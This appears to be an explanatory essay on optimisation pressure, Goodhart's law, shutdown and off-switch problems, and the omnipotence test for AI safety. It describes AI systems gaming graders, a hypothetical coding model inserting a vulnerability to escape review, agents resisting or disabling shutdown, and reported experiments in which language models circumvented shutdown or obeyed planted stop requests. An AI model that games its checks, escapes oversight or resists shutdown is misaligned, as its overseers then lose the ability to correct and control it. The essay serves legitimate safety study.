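# Optimisation pressure, the omnipotence test, and how much optimisation a safe AI design must withstand

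## Optimisation, optimisation pressure and proxy goals

Optimisation pressure is the strength with which a process selects for a high score on some measure. Much of the worry in AI alignment, the field that tries to make AI systems do what their designers want, is about strong searches aimed at slightly wrong targets. One response is a design rule that a search should not be directed at an outcome its designers would not want it to find. Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the earliest writers on alignment, gave the rule its strictest form in the omnipotence test, which an AI passes if it would still be safe after suddenly knowing everything and being able to bring about any outcome. Other researchers think the test is far stricter than a real system needs. Following the dispute requires knowing what counts as optimisation, how people measure it, and what it does to a goal that is only roughly right.

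### Search and selection

Optimisation here means any search or selection process that favours options scoring higher on some measure. One example is the puzzle of drawing 50 dots and joining as many pairs as possible with lines, without making a triangle or a loop of four. In *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale*, Georgiev, Gómez-Serrano and colleagues (2025) describe the standard method, which starts from a random drawing, adds or removes a line, keeps the change if the score goes up, and repeats until no small change helps. This method requires no understanding of graphs and no desires.

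Optimisation occurs in three places in an AI system. Training is a search over parameters, the millions or billions of numbers that determine how a neural network behaves. The training algorithm repeatedly adjusts them in whichever direction improves the score. A planner searches over courses of action, predicts where each one leads, and picks the one whose predicted result scores best, as a chess program does with moves. Sampling is a simpler process in which the trained model writes several answers to one question, something scores them, and the user sees only the highest-scoring one.

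One search can also select among other searches. AlphaEvolve, the Google DeepMind system that Georgiev and colleagues tested on 67 mathematical problems, uses a language model to write variations on computer programs, then scores them and keeps the programs that score well. In its usual mode, those programs are search procedures. Each runs for a fixed time, say 100 seconds, and may try millions of candidate solutions. Whether training a large neural network also produces something that searches is a separate and harder question, because nobody wrote a search into the network.

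### Optimisation power in bits

Yudkowsky (2008), in *Optimization*, proposed a way to put a number on all this, and six weeks later he worked it out at more length in *Measuring Optimization Power*. The measure needs a ranking of outcomes from worst to best, and a way of saying how much of the space of possibilities each outcome takes up (if the outcomes are finite in number, one can simply count them). Take the outcome that the process reached, find the share of all outcomes that rank at least as high, and then:

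optimisation power = −log₂(share of outcomes at least as good as the one reached)

Suppose a process picks the best of 1,024 random options, each with equal weight. Only one option in 1,024 is as good as the result, and 1,024 is 2 to the power 10, so the process has exerted 10 bits of optimisation. *Towards Measures of Optimisation*, a 2023 review of such measures, gives the example of reaching the second best of eight outcomes, which comes to 2 bits because two of the eight do at least that well. Each further bit halves the share of outcomes at least as good as the result. The measure uses a logarithm because the raw improbabilities become unmanageably large. Yudkowsky remarks that one would have to shuffle the letters of a book far more than a trillion times to get a play as good as Shakespeare's.

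The baseline in this formula is hard to define. *How to measure optimisation power*, a later forum post, asks "what exactly is meant by a million random tries?", and readers of the 2023 review raised the same question. One of them pointed out that getting a taco is easy in Berkeley and hard in a desert, so the number of bits depends on what would have happened by default, and working out that default may be most of the problem. The same reader imagined two buttons, one that produces the best possible world and one that produces a taco. Pressing either takes the same effort, yet the measure assigns far more optimisation power to pressing the first.

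That last example shows why it helps to keep power and pressure apart. A commenter on Yudkowsky's post argued, roughly, that an observer can judge power from the result without knowing how the process works inside, while effort or pressure depends on the searcher and how much computation it uses. Pressure is the part a designer can raise or lower, by changing the amount of training, the depth of planning or the number of samples. Bits describe how improbable the result was. Yudkowsky granted that nobody can calculate the exact figure for most real problems, and he offered the measure as an ideal to guide thinking.

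### Best-of-n and KL divergence

With language models the baseline problem nearly disappears, because the model before optimisation is an obvious default. The simplest way to optimise such a model is best-of-n selection, which means drawing n answers, scoring them all and keeping the one with the highest score. OpenAI's 2022 post *Measuring Goodhart's law* reports that choosing the best of 64 answers beat reinforcement learning (training by reward) on WebGPT, a model that answered questions by browsing the web, though perhaps partly because 64 attempts could visit many more websites.

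The usual measure of how far such a procedure has moved a model is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. If p is the original distribution over answers and q is the optimised one, the KL divergence is the average of ln(q/p) over answers drawn from q, where q/p is the factor by which an answer's probability has changed. It is zero if the distribution has not changed. Because the logarithm is natural, the unit is the nat, which is about 1.44 bits.

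KL divergence is closely related to Yudkowsky's measure. A procedure that keeps drawing answers until one lands in the top 1/1,024 of the original distribution makes every answer in that slice 1,024 times more likely, so the KL divergence is ln 1,024 nats, which is again 10 bits. Best-of-n with 1,024 draws approximates this procedure, but about 37 per cent of the time no draw lands in the top 1/1,024 and the winner comes from a little further down.

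A short calculation gives the size of the blur. Give each answer a rank u between 0 and 1, the share of answers that it beats. Under the original model u is uniform. The chance that all n draws fall below a given u is uⁿ, so the winner's rank has density n·uⁿ⁻¹. Averaging ln(n·uⁿ⁻¹) over the winner's rank gives ln n plus (n − 1) times the average of ln u, and that average is −1/n. Hence:

KL divergence of best-of-n = ln n − (n − 1)/n

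| n | Top 1/n exactly, in bits | Best-of-n formula, in nats | Best-of-n formula, in bits |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 2 | 0.64 | 0.9 |
| 64 | 6 | 3.17 | 4.6 |
| 1,024 | 10 | 5.93 | 8.6 |
| 60,000 | 15.9 | 10.0 | 14.4 |

The growth is logarithmic, so best-of-n gets expensive quickly, and people who want more optimisation than this turn to reinforcement learning.

The calculation assumed that ranks form a continuum with no ties. Mroueh (2024), in *Information Theoretic Guarantees For Policy Alignment In Large Language Models*, proves that the formula is exact when every answer has its own score and the distribution of scores is continuous and strictly increasing. Real language models choose among a finite set of answers, and for them the formula is only an upper bound. Much of the literature had treated it as an equality until Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues (2024) gave a counterexample in *Theoretical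 Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy*. In their example, a model gives one of two answers with equal probability, and one answer is better than the other. However large n becomes, selection can at most make the better answer certain, which doubles its probability. The true divergence therefore never exceeds one bit (ln 2 nats), whereas the formula gives 8.6 bits at n = 1,024.

The bound is close when the model is unlikely to produce the same answer twice among the n draws (precisely, when n² times the probability of the likeliest answer is far below 1). This condition should hold for long free-form answers when n is modest, but it fails for yes-or-no questions. Even a correct figure needs careful interpretation, because KL divergence measures how far the model has moved, not whether it has improved. OpenAI found that the same number of nats produces different amounts of improvement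 under best-of-n and reinforcement learning.

### Proxies, graders and Goodhart's law

The true objective is what the designers want, and computers can rarely score it directly. OpenAI's examples include how helpful or how accurate a response is, which a person can judge only by checking carefully. Designers therefore use a proxy, a measurable stand-in for the true objective. A grader does the scoring, and it can be a person, a piece of code or another neural network. In much language-model training, the grader is a reward model, a network trained to predict human preferences. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) describe the reward model as an imperfect proxy in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*.

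Goodhart's law, which comes from economics, is usually quoted as "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." Optimising a proxy therefore tends to make it a less reliable measure of the true objective. Mathematicians and experimenters have since worked out some of the conditions under which this does and does not happen.

Anca Dragan, who works on AI safety and alignment at Google DeepMind, joked in a talk that some software engineers aim to deploy code changes so that they get promoted (*Implications of Human Model Misspecification for Alignment*, 2024). Counting deployments is a fair way to identify useful engineers as long as nobody is trying to raise the count. Once promotions depend on it, an engineer can get promoted by shipping changes that nobody needed.

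Terence Tao's blog post *math discovery at scale* (November 2025) describes an AI example. Tao and three other mathematicians were testing AlphaEvolve, and asked it for a set of points in which every point has four others at exactly the same distance from it. Computers round off decimals, so their grader accepted distances as equal if they agreed to a high numerical precision. AlphaEvolve got an excellent score for a geometrically worthless answer by placing many of the points almost on top of one another, where the differences in distance were too small for the grader to detect.

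The grader's error had been there from the start, but a mathematician trying out shapes by hand would probably never have run into it, so the grader would have been good enough for that user. The search tried a great many candidates without taking the problem's purpose into account, and this made a rounding tolerance the main feature of the answer. The word "promptly" suggests that the search didn't need to be extreme to do this.

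The team repaired the grader and left the search as strong as before. They used exact arithmetic where they could, and elsewhere assumed the worst about any uncertainty in measurement. On the moving sofa problem, which asks for the largest shape that can get round a corner in a corridor, their grader counted only the parts of the sofa that provably stayed inside the corridor at every moment. AlphaEvolve then rediscovered the best known sofa. This worked because mathematics allows proof. *Evolving Local Corrections for Global Constructions in Combinatorics* (2026), which applies AlphaEvolve to three further problems, still leaves the mathematician to design scores that "genuinely reflect the intended mathematics". Nobody has a comparable way to prove that a score reflects helpfulness.

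### Agents as searches over strategies

The searches described so far are tools that someone applies to a problem. The design rule this subject begins with depends on thinking of an agent, a system that chooses actions for their expected results, in the same way. Yudkowsky extended his measure to agents by asking how improbably good a plan is, by the agent's own standards, compared with all the plans it might have followed. An agent can then be seen as a search over strategies, scored by its goal.

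An agent needs a utility function to choose between uncertain outcomes, but a simpler optimiser can do without one. A commenter on *Towards Measures of Optimisation* gave the example of five outcomes ranked from A, the worst, to E, the best. The ranking alone is not enough to choose between a 30 per cent chance of B with a 70 per cent chance of D, and a 40 per cent chance of A with a 60 per cent chance of E. The agent also has to put numbers on how much better E is than D, and those numbers are a utility function. According to the commenter, gradient descent, the usual training algorithm for neural networks, does not need one because it only follows the slope of the score.

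If an agent is a search, its behaviour depends on its options as much as on its goal. Dragan illustrates this with a hypothetical coding model. Its trainers reward it when the changes it writes get deployed, and it learns to pursue deployment, which is close to what they wanted but not the same. While people review every change, the best strategy is to write code that passes review. Later the trainers trust the model more and let it run some experiments unreviewed. The highest-scoring strategy may then be to insert a vulnerability into the codebase that lets it deploy changes without oversight from then on. The model has the same goal as before and has not become malicious, but a better-scoring plan is now available to it, just as the piled-up points were available to AlphaEvolve.

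It is debatable how well this picture fits real systems. Something can be heavily optimised without doing any optimisation itself. For example, Yudkowsky counts a Toyota Corolla as an optimised object, but a Corolla does not search for anything. Dragan allows that a trained network might plan internally, or might use a set of heuristics that happens to generalise well. She thinks the large risks arise only if models can pursue a goal coherently in situations unlike their training, and that otherwise "we're okay".

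But suppose the picture does fit at least some future systems. Then wherever an agent's goal differs from the true objective, a better search may find a worse outcome. A grader that works well on a thousand candidates may fail on a billion. A designer therefore has to decide how much optimisation the design should withstand. They can require it to be safe under any amount, or they can estimate how much it will actually face and build for that.

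## The principle of not running a search whose success would harm you

A designer can sometimes make that choice matter less by declining to run a search that would do harm if it succeeded, since the strength of the search is then irrelevant. *Corrigibility* (Soares, Fallenstein, Yudkowsky and Armstrong, 2015) gave an early version of this rule while discussing a proposal to add a penalty for deception to an AI's goal. The four authors objected that the AI could still gain by misleading its programmers, so the penalty would only push it to look for ways of misleading them that the written definition of deception had missed. They wrote that when programmers set a computer to run a search whose success would harm them, "we have already done something wrong, even if we believe the search will fail."

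Yudkowsky later turned this into a general design rule. *Non-adversarial principle*, one of the pages he wrote for the reference site Arbital, holds that an advanced AI should be designed so that it never comes into conflict with its operators. No part of the system should be looking for a way to outwit them. In these pages, an AI "wants" an outcome if its search favours plans that lead there, and the word implies nothing about feelings.

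### Why a failed search still counts against the design

One of Arbital's three reasons for the rule is that designers are responsible for what their AI computes. Everything that happens inside a computer follows from somebody's design, even when an AI rewrites its own code, because the new code is a consequence of the old. The designers therefore choose, directly or indirectly, every computation that runs, and they should not choose one that searches for ways to hurt them. This is harder to apply to neural networks, because nobody writes the computation that training produces. The designers are still responsible for running it, but they cannot delete a harmful search that they have not found.

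Another reason is that nobody can be confident a search will find nothing. If designers disconnect an AI's hardware to keep it off the internet, their safety depends on every route being closed, and they can only close the routes they think of. Arbital mentions an AI that produces mobile phone signals by carefully timing its memory accesses, and an AI that talks its operators into connecting it. It points out that neither would be the real surprise, because a person has already thought of both.

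Soares and colleagues cite a 2002 experiment in which Jon Bird and Paul Layzell used an evolutionary algorithm to design an oscillator, a circuit that generates a repeating signal. One solution turned the tracks on the circuit board into a radio and picked up signals from nearby computers. The search covered possibilities the experimenters had not considered, even though it was not set up to oppose them. A search for ways past a safety measure could do the same.

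The remaining reason is that a harmful search uses computing power even when it fails. The waste is minor, but running a search that one hopes will fail is a sign that the design is working against itself. The 2015 paper compares this to a toaster that burns the bread. A sensible engineer would fix the heating coil rather than add a small refrigerator to compete with it. The main reason to avoid such a search is still that it may find strategies nobody imagined, and this reason gets stronger as the search becomes more powerful.

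### Directing, limiting and opposing

Arbital's *Directing, vs. limiting, vs. opposing* sorts safety measures by what they do to the search. Directing means the AI computes the right action in a domain. It would use full internet access well, because it aims at good outcomes and understands which actions lead to them. Limiting means the AI does not think or act in a domain where its goals are not yet right. If somebody suddenly connects it to the internet, it does nothing with the connection, because its programmers have not approved that domain. Opposing means the AI would act badly if it could, and the designers try to stop it from succeeding. They might disconnect it and then put its processors in a Faraday cage, a metal enclosure that blocks radio signals.

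Directing and limiting both satisfy the non-adversarial principle. A well-directed search can run because its success would do no harm, and a limited AI never runs the harmful search. Opposing violates the principle because it lets the harmful search run while trying to make it find nothing.

Some years earlier, Stuart Armstrong's *Utility indifference* (2010) had described the weakness of opposing an AI. In his example, a person sits with a finger on a detonator, ready to destroy an AI at the first hint of defection. The AI then has a reason to take control of the explosives, the detonator or the person. Armstrong thought this safeguard would be only a slight extra difficulty for an extremely intelligent AI.

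Yudkowsky accepts opposing measures as a backup. It would be reckless to build a nuclear power station without a concrete shell to contain a meltdown, but nobody plans to let the core melt down on the grounds that the shell will hold. Similarly, he would keep an AI under development off the internet but design it as though it will get access anyway.

Yudkowsky, in *Niceness is the first line of defense* (2017), puts this as an order of work. Designers should first imagine that every opposing measure is missing and try to build an AI that still does not want to hurt them. Cages and disconnected cables come afterwards, as a second line. (The omnipotence test pushes the same exercise further.)

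This ordering affects how engineers should react when a barrier works. On Yudkowsky's view, if an AI tries to escape and the barrier stops it, the first line of defence has already failed. The operators should be astonished and look for the assumption that was wrong, rather than record a success.

### The off-switch

An off-switch is harder to build than it looks, because being switched off interferes with almost any goal. *Shutdown problem* (Yudkowsky, 2016) gives the example of an AI whose only goal is to bring somebody coffee. The AI has no fear of death, but it can't deliver the coffee if it is off, so plans in which it stays on score better.

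If the AI is allowed to think about the switch, the principle requires it to want several things at once:

- that the switch exists;
- that it saves its state and stops after somebody presses the switch;
- that the position of the switch follows the operators' decisions, including when they change their minds;
- that it has no influence on whether they decide to press it;
- that nothing happens after the press except an orderly stop.

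The alternative is to limit the AI so that it never makes plans involving the switch or takes the switch into account in its other plans.

Simple attempts to meet these conditions tend to move the problem elsewhere. A programmer might write a shutdown function into the AI's code. But Arbital's *Utility indifference* points out that if the AI can edit that code and is still searching for ways to deliver coffee, it does better by removing the function. The programmer could then make the existence of a shutdown switch part of the goal, but the AI would keep the switch and try to stop anyone from pressing it. If the goal also says that the switch should be pressed whenever the humans want it pressed, the AI has a reason to stop them from wanting that. If the programmer adds a desire to shut down after the press, the AI can build a second agent to deliver the coffee after the AI has shut down.

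Forbidding the AI to think about the switch may not work either. The switch is part of the world, so a system that looks for the best explanation of what it observes will tend to form some representation of the switch.

It is also unclear how much the AI should care about its safety measures. In *The AI must tolerate your safety measures* (2017), Yudkowsky recommends aiming mostly for an AI that leaves them alone, because one that badly wanted to stay inside a sealed environment, for example, might build a superintelligence outside to keep it there. But a completely indifferent AI would have no reason to copy safety code that doesn't serve its goal into its next version, so the AI needs some positive motivation to keep the safety measures, and that motivation has to carry over to each new version.

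### Why indifference is hard to arrange

Soares and colleagues studied the problem in a small mathematical model. The agent acts, the programmers either press the button or don't, and the agent acts again. Its utility comes from its ordinary goal if the button is not pressed, and from a separate shutdown goal if it is.

Some made-up numbers show what goes wrong. Say the ordinary work is worth 10 to the agent, and the programmers press the button half the time if the agent does not interfere. Interfering takes effort, which cuts the value of the ordinary work to 9. In return, the agent can bring the chance of a press down to 10 per cent or up to 90 per cent. Its expected utility then depends on how much a successful shutdown is worth to it:

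| Value of shutting down | Leave the button alone | Prevent a press | Cause a press |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 6 | **8.3** | 2.7 |
| 10 | **10** | 9.1 | 9.9 |
| 20 | 15 | 10.1 | **18.9** |

The agent leaves the button alone only in the middle row, where both outcomes are worth about the same. When shutdown is worth too much, the results can be worse than they look, because an agent that cannot reach its own button might do something harmful to get the programmers to press it.

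Setting the values equal at the start is not enough, because they change. An agent that starts out indifferent and then wins the lottery has a lot more to gain by staying on. Armstrong's idea, which the paper adapts, is to add a correction to the shutdown utility for each possible first action *a*:

correction(*a*) = expected ordinary utility if the button is not pressed − expected shutdown utility if it is pressed

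The agent now always values both branches equally, so it will not give up anything to change the odds of a press. It also shuts down properly when somebody presses the button, because the correction is fixed by then and cannot affect its last choice.

But the correction also cancels losses that should matter. Suppose the agent is writing software to run heavy machinery on a building site. If the machinery doesn't respond to the shutdown button, the expected shutdown utility falls, but the correction rises by the same amount. The agent therefore won't accept even a tiny delay to make the machinery stop on command.

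The agent also gains a reason to press its own button. For example, suppose a coin toss gives it an ordinary utility of 10 for heads and 0 for tails. Just watching the toss has an expected utility of 5. But the agent could build a small arm that presses the button whenever the coin lands tails. The button then stays unpressed only after heads, so the ordinary utility in the unpressed case is 10. The correction raises the utility of the pressed case to 10 as well, so the agent builds the arm, as if being switched off after tails could prevent tails.

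Other versions have similar faults. Arbital describes one in which the AI always treats the chance of a button press as 25 per cent, so it sees no point in trying to change that chance. If an asteroid is 99 per cent likely to hit the Earth, this AI can commit to pressing the button if and only if the asteroid hits. It would then wrongly conclude that it had cut the chance of a collision to 25 per cent.

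Simpler systems are easier to stop. Laurent Orseau and Armstrong found that an agent trained with Q-learning, a standard method of training by reward, does not learn to avoid interruption. The agent rates each situation by the best next step available from it, as if it will always get to take that step, so interruptions do not lower the rating. This result applies only to agents that cannot inspect or rewrite themselves.

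### Harmful searches inside harmless ones

The off-switch is one example of how a search people want to run can contain searches they do not want. A planner looking for ways to deliver coffee has to solve smaller problems first, such as finding the kitchen and getting through the door. It also has to stay switched on until the coffee arrives. A sufficiently capable planner will, by default, look for ways to do that too, and some of those ways involve disabling the switch or stopping a person from using it.

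The designers therefore cannot tell from the AI's goal alone whether they are following the principle. The goal "bring coffee" mentions neither people nor switches. A robot that can only steer around furniture will never reach the dangerous part of the problem, but one that can consider any action may reach it quickly, as Dragan's coding model did once it could run experiments without review.

Arbital suggests that designers may need a way to control which computations start which others, so that a search for coffee does not start a search for ways to disable switches, but offers no method. A different approach, mild optimisation, means pursuing a goal well enough and then stopping, which would make the search less likely to get that far.

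### Later off-switch designs

Dylan Hadfield-Menell, Anca Dragan and two colleagues proposed making the agent unsure of its own objective. If the agent is trying to do what a person wants but does not know what that is, an attempt to switch it off is evidence that it was about to do something bad, so it has a reason to keep the switch working. *The Veto Variable* (2026) notes, as the four researchers had themselves, that an agent that can get the same information elsewhere may prefer to disable the switch, learn what it needs to know and then decide for itself.

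Soares and colleagues had a more basic worry about uncertainty. Suppose programmers tell an AI to maximise people's inner satisfaction and leave it to learn what satisfies them. It might study whether opiates or stimulants work better. If the horrified programmers then tried to turn it off, it would resist, because their mistake was in the instructions for learning, which the AI does not doubt. *Corrigibility Transformation* (2025) similarly objects that the proposal needs an AI that is already trying to serve a human's goals, which is an unsolved problem. The paper's own method is meant to make an agent accept correction whatever the agent's goal is.

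Thornley (2024), in *The Shutdown Problem*, proved three theorems suggesting that agents which meet some innocent-looking conditions will often try to prevent or cause the pressing of their shutdown button, even when they must give something up to do so. *What's Hard About The Shutdown Problem* gives an intuitive version. A safe agent should refuse to spend resources on getting the button pressed or keeping it unpressed, but should be willing to spend them on its other aims. Such an agent seems to have no preference between the two outcomes, which is hard to achieve if it ranks everything on a single scale.

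Thornley's solution is to stop ranking all futures on a single scale. The agent prefers one future to another only if both last equally long, so it never has a reason to make itself run for longer. Thorstad (2026), in *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, describes a test in which Carissa Cullen and colleagues trained agents to behave this way in simple grid games. The agents collected nearly as many coins as they could in a game of any given length, and chose between lengths almost at random.

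Thorstad objects that this gives up too much. In his example, an agent can press a button to extend a game from two moves to five and pick up more coins. An ordinary agent presses it, while the neutral agent presses it only about half the time, however many coins the longer game offers. Cullen and her colleagues acknowledge this drawback. Whether it is acceptable depends on how likely the ordinary agent is to resist a real shutdown.

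*Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (2025) argues that no single reward can meet all five of the 2015 paper's requirements across a broad class of decision problems. It instead proposes several rewards in strict order of priority, so that the task counts only once safety is settled. Someone still has to define a safe shutdown, because stopping a crane the instant a signal arrives could endanger the people underneath it.

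### Do current models resist being switched off?

Thorstad also doubts that the theorems establish as much as people have inferred from them. He gives the example of his dog, which would rather eat something disgusting off the pavement but drops it when told to. The theorem he examines describes an agent that has not yet been asked to stop. A request gives the agent new information, and it may respond if it cares at all about human wishes. This is a fair point about the theorem, but it assumes that the designers have already made the agent care, which in Arbital's terms means the directing has partly worked.

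Jeremy Schlatter and colleagues gave thirteen language models a series of maths problems and warned them partway through that asking for the next one would shut them down. The three most capable models, Grok 4 and OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5, got around the shutdown 88 to 95 per cent of the time. Telling them to allow it cut the rate to 2 per cent or less for o3 and GPT-5, but only to 72 per cent for Grok 4. Researchers at Google DeepMind then found that telling three leading models exactly how to comply removed the resistance, which suggests that confusion explained much of it.

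Biyani, Luyasu and colleagues (2026), in *ShutdownMod*, reduced that ambiguity by letting models check whether a stop request came from their operator. They inserted requests into recorded work sessions 63,000 times across seven recent models. The models failed to comply in 0.8 to 3.6 per cent of cases, depending on the setting, and the highest rate for any one model was 11.7 per cent. Some carried on even after confirming that the request was genuine. One model, Kimi K3, took a warning about its budget as a reason to hurry: "I need to quickly apply the fix before running out of budget".

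Carrying on with a task after being told to stop looks a little like the coffee example, but it is very different from plotting to keep a switch out of reach. The experiment tested only whether models stop when told to, not whether they would try to prevent the request, which is the harder condition.

A model can also be too willing to obey stop requests. In a version without the signature check, the researchers hid fake stop requests in files that the models had to read, and Gemini 3.1 Pro obeyed 26 out of 32. If anybody can stop a model by editing a spreadsheet, the operators don't control when it stops either.

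### Nobody knows how to build such an agent

The obvious objection to the non-adversarial principle is that nobody can build what it asks for. Yudkowsky concedes this, and Arbital calls implementing the principle a "major open problem". The *Corrigibility* paper left its off-switch puzzle unsolved. Eleven years later, *The Law of Stop* (Perez, 2026) reports real progress on the engineering side but still no robust solution.

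A design can be dangerous even if nobody has a better one, so the objection does not show that the principle is wrong. It does leave open what people should do in the meantime. Soares and colleagues argued that if a project cannot produce agents that accept correction, that seems reason enough to abandon it. Other researchers expect somebody to build advanced AI anyway, and plan for systems that may turn out to be adversarial.

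## The omnipotence test and the demand for safety at any strength

A designer who accepts the non-adversarial principle still has to find the harmful searches in a design before running it. Yudkowsky's Arbital page *Omnipotence test for AI safety* (2016) offers a thought experiment for doing so. Suppose the AI suddenly knew every fact and could bring about any possible outcome just by choosing it. If it would then do something terrible, its search already favoured that outcome, and only a lack of knowledge or power had kept the AI from reaching it.

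### What counts as passing

An AI passes if its designers can expect it to stay aligned, cause no catastrophe, or fail safely under those conditions. The test covers agents meant to act in the real world, so it does not apply to a program that only picks chess moves. Yudkowsky adds the policy that when designers can predict that an agent might act destructively if it had unlimited power, they should treat this as a bug, even if they are sure the agent will never have such power. He calls a design without such bugs omni-safe.

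An AI can pass the omnipotence test by detecting that something very odd has happened, saving its state to disk and stopping until a person has looked at it. The standard is therefore lower than it sounds, because the AI does not have to use unlimited power well. Yudkowsky allows that there may be no safe way for it to use such power at all.

### Why an impossible case should matter

Yudkowsky starts with the guesses people make when they explain why an AI is safe. They may assume that it won't learn a password, that it has no route to the internet, or that it cannot improve faster than its operators can react. Some of these guesses can be wrong without causing harm because another safeguard catches the failure, but others are load-bearing, meaning that people get hurt if they are false. Nearly all such guesses would be false for an all-knowing and all-powerful AI, so imagining one shows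 designers which guesses they were relying on.

This part of the argument is hard to fault, because listing assumptions takes little effort and the designer can still decide to keep some of them.

Yudkowsky then argues that nobody can be very confident in such guesses, because there are obstacles to knowing the most an advanced AI could do or how quickly it could do it. This empirical claim could turn out to be true of some abilities and false of others.

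The most disputed claim is that a failure in an extreme case exposes a general flaw. Yudkowsky imagines NASA finding that if four planets line up, its code will crash and a rocket's engines will explode. Even if no such alignment is due for a century, NASA would conclude that the program has a serious bug rather than carry on, since correct code does not blow up the rocket under any arrangement of planets.

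Engineers don't treat every extreme failure as a bug. A footbridge would collapse under a battleship, but its designers know roughly what load it can bear and why. The rocket is different because steering doesn't get harder when planets line up. Its code might divide by the difference between two angles, which the alignment makes zero. The same division could then fail on an ordinary day when two other angles happen to match. A failure that will never occur in practice is evidence of one that could when the same mechanism would cause both.

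In an agent, the shared mechanism is its ranking of outcomes. An agent that ranks some terrible outcome above every acceptable one uses the same ranking for its everyday choices. Someone who had asked what an all-powerful search would do with AlphaEvolve's faulty grader might have noticed that piling the points on top of one another scores higher than any legitimate arrangement. The real search was far from all-powerful, but it found a version of the same trick.

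An agent's ranking of options can be right about every option it will ever have and wrong only about options it will never have. A delivery robot that ranks routes only by travel time would drive through walls if it could, but this error is harmless if its motors can never break a wall. Failing the omnipotence test is therefore much stronger evidence of danger for an AI whose abilities keep growing than for one whose options are fixed, because the growing AI may later gain the options that its ranking gets wrong.

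Whether exotic failures are worth fixing also depends on the stakes. Arbital's *AI safety mindset* accepts that fixing every one may be a poor use of resources for a word processor. It recommends the practice for space probes, for the control rods of nuclear reactors and, above all, for advanced AI, where nobody can wait for something to break before fixing it. This argument weighs the harm from a failure against the effort of preventing it, so it can hold even if most exotic failures would never have led to a real one. But then it depends on how much effort the fixes take and what else that effort could have prevented.

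### Four designs under the test

Soares, then executive director of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), used an example from the film *Fantasia* in his 2017 talk *Ensuring Smarter-than-human Intelligence Has a Positive Outcome*. In the film, Mickey Mouse enchants a broom to fill a cauldron with water. Soares treated the broom as a planner that scores 1 if the cauldron is full and 0 if it isn't.

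This planner maximises a proxy, and it fails the test. Even with a goal that looks modest, a broom that is 99.9 per cent sure the cauldron is full can always use spare resources to become slightly more certain. For example, it might fetch more water in case of a leak. With unlimited power, it would put everything it could into protecting the water level and stop Mickey from switching it off. A planner of this type passes only if the highest-scoring outcome happens to be one that people would accept.

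Proxies that sound much better than a full cauldron can fail too. The AI researcher Jürgen Schmidhuber suggested that an AI rewarded for improving the compression of its sensory data would be motivated to do science and make art. According to Arbital, it would score far higher by building devices that encrypt endless streams of zeros and then reveal the key, because data that had looked random would then compress to almost nothing. Asking what the AI would do with unlimited power reveals this flaw, which is easy to miss if we ask what it would probably do and think of science and art.

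The same broom still fails the test inside a sealed machine, because the walls limit what it can do but don't change how it ranks outcomes.

Arbital has a story about how much confidence such walls deserve. A builder writes a program that performs a dangerous action only after receiving the right password. He proves mathematically that it can answer only "Yep" or "Nope", and puts the machine in a fortress with a twelve-key door, explosives in the walls and its own electricity supply. The proof is correct, but it doesn't cover how long the program takes to answer. The program checks the password one character at a time and stops at the first mistake, so a guess with the right first letter takes slightly longer to reject. An attacker can send a million guesses down the network cable, measure the delays, and recover the password letter by letter.

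A planner limited to approved kinds of action does better. New powers open up new options, but the broom ignores them until somebody adds them to the approved list. Yudkowsky prefers this to a list of forbidden actions, which would have to anticipate every bad option, but he requires the AI to interpret the approved list narrowly. In *Fantasia*, the broom floods the workshop using only buckets of water, so if Mickey approved carrying buckets in general, he would be approving the flood too.

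Unlimited knowledge is harder to handle here than unlimited power. Suppose the approved list includes talking to the operators. A planner that knew everything about them might find a sentence that leads them to do something disastrous, and saying it would not break any rule. So the limited planner passes only if every approved action stays harmless even when a planner with perfect knowledge selects it. That is plausible if the task is carrying five buckets, but not if it involves open-ended conversation.

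The remaining design suspends itself when it gains a capability that nobody has approved. Yudkowsky contrasts it with an AI that programmers watch and can pause, which is safe only if the programmers are quicker than the AI. The self-suspending AI waits for approval, so it doesn't matter how fast it gained the capability. It passes the test if it reliably notices the gain and stops.

### Whether the detector must pass too

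Both conditions are harder to meet than they look. An agent that can bring about any outcome can bring about one in which the detector reports nothing unusual. Designers who assume the agent couldn't fool the detector are making the sort of guess that the test was supposed to remove. They need an agent that does not favour plans in which the detector fails, which is the off-switch problem again.

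Designers could instead make the program check for new capabilities before letting its planner use them. This still assumes that their code runs in the intended order, but they have more control over that than over every possible route out of a building.

The detector also needs a measure of capability, and any such measure is a proxy. Yudkowsky suggests suspending the system once it improves by more than a set amount. Small gains could each stay under that limit but together exceed it, unless the detector compares the AI with the last version that somebody approved. The design also needs a definition of stopping that the agent can't meet while a second agent finishes the job, as in the coffee example.

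In a 2017 dialogue, Yudkowsky claims only that this design is safe "so long as the system works as intended", and says that a possible malfunction is a better problem to have than a system that hurts people even when it works. This seems right. Passing the test would make a design omni-safe, meaning that its intended behaviour is harmless at any strength. The design could still contain a mistake, which may do more harm in a stronger AI.

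### Omniscience in a trained neural network

All four designs keep the goal separate from the knowledge. A designer can therefore imagine giving the broom perfect predictions without changing its score, and work out what it would choose. Nobody knows how to make that separation in a trained neural network, where the same parameters hold both what it has learned about the world and whatever makes it prefer one answer to another. There is no agreed way to add every fact without changing anything else, and different ways might produce different behaviour.

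Maier, Maier and David (2025) argue in *Take Goodhart Seriously* that, in realistic conditions, a network does not simply pursue the objective its trainers gave it. The network may be unable to represent the best solution exactly, it learns from limited data, and training usually stops short of the best parameters. These errors make the trained network depart from the intended objective even if the trainers specified it perfectly, so asking what would maximise that objective may not be enough to predict what the network will do.

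Soares gives human evolution as a precedent. Natural selection favoured only the spread of genes, yet it produced people who value love, justice and good food for their own sake. The difference between what selection favoured and what people value was easy to miss until contraception gave people a new option. Soares expects training to produce goals that closely match the intended one at first but diverge from it once the system has many more options. On this view, the extreme case is the informative one, but nobody can predict its result from the training objective.

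On one reading of the test, a failure counts only when designers can predict it, so a network that nobody understands seems to pass because it has no known bugs. On a second reading, uncertainty counts against a design, so the network fails. Yudkowsky's wording favours the second reading, since he says that a "lack of assured reliability" in the extreme case also exposes a flaw. But probably every large network built so far would fail on that reading, so the test could not help anyone choose between two of them.

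A commenter on *AI safety mindset* similarly complained that the page defends the reasonable assumption that something built to maximise may maximise very well, but not the much more speculative assumption that any impressive use of gradient descent may produce a malicious superintelligence. A reply again cited evolution, a simple search that produced minds with goals of their own.

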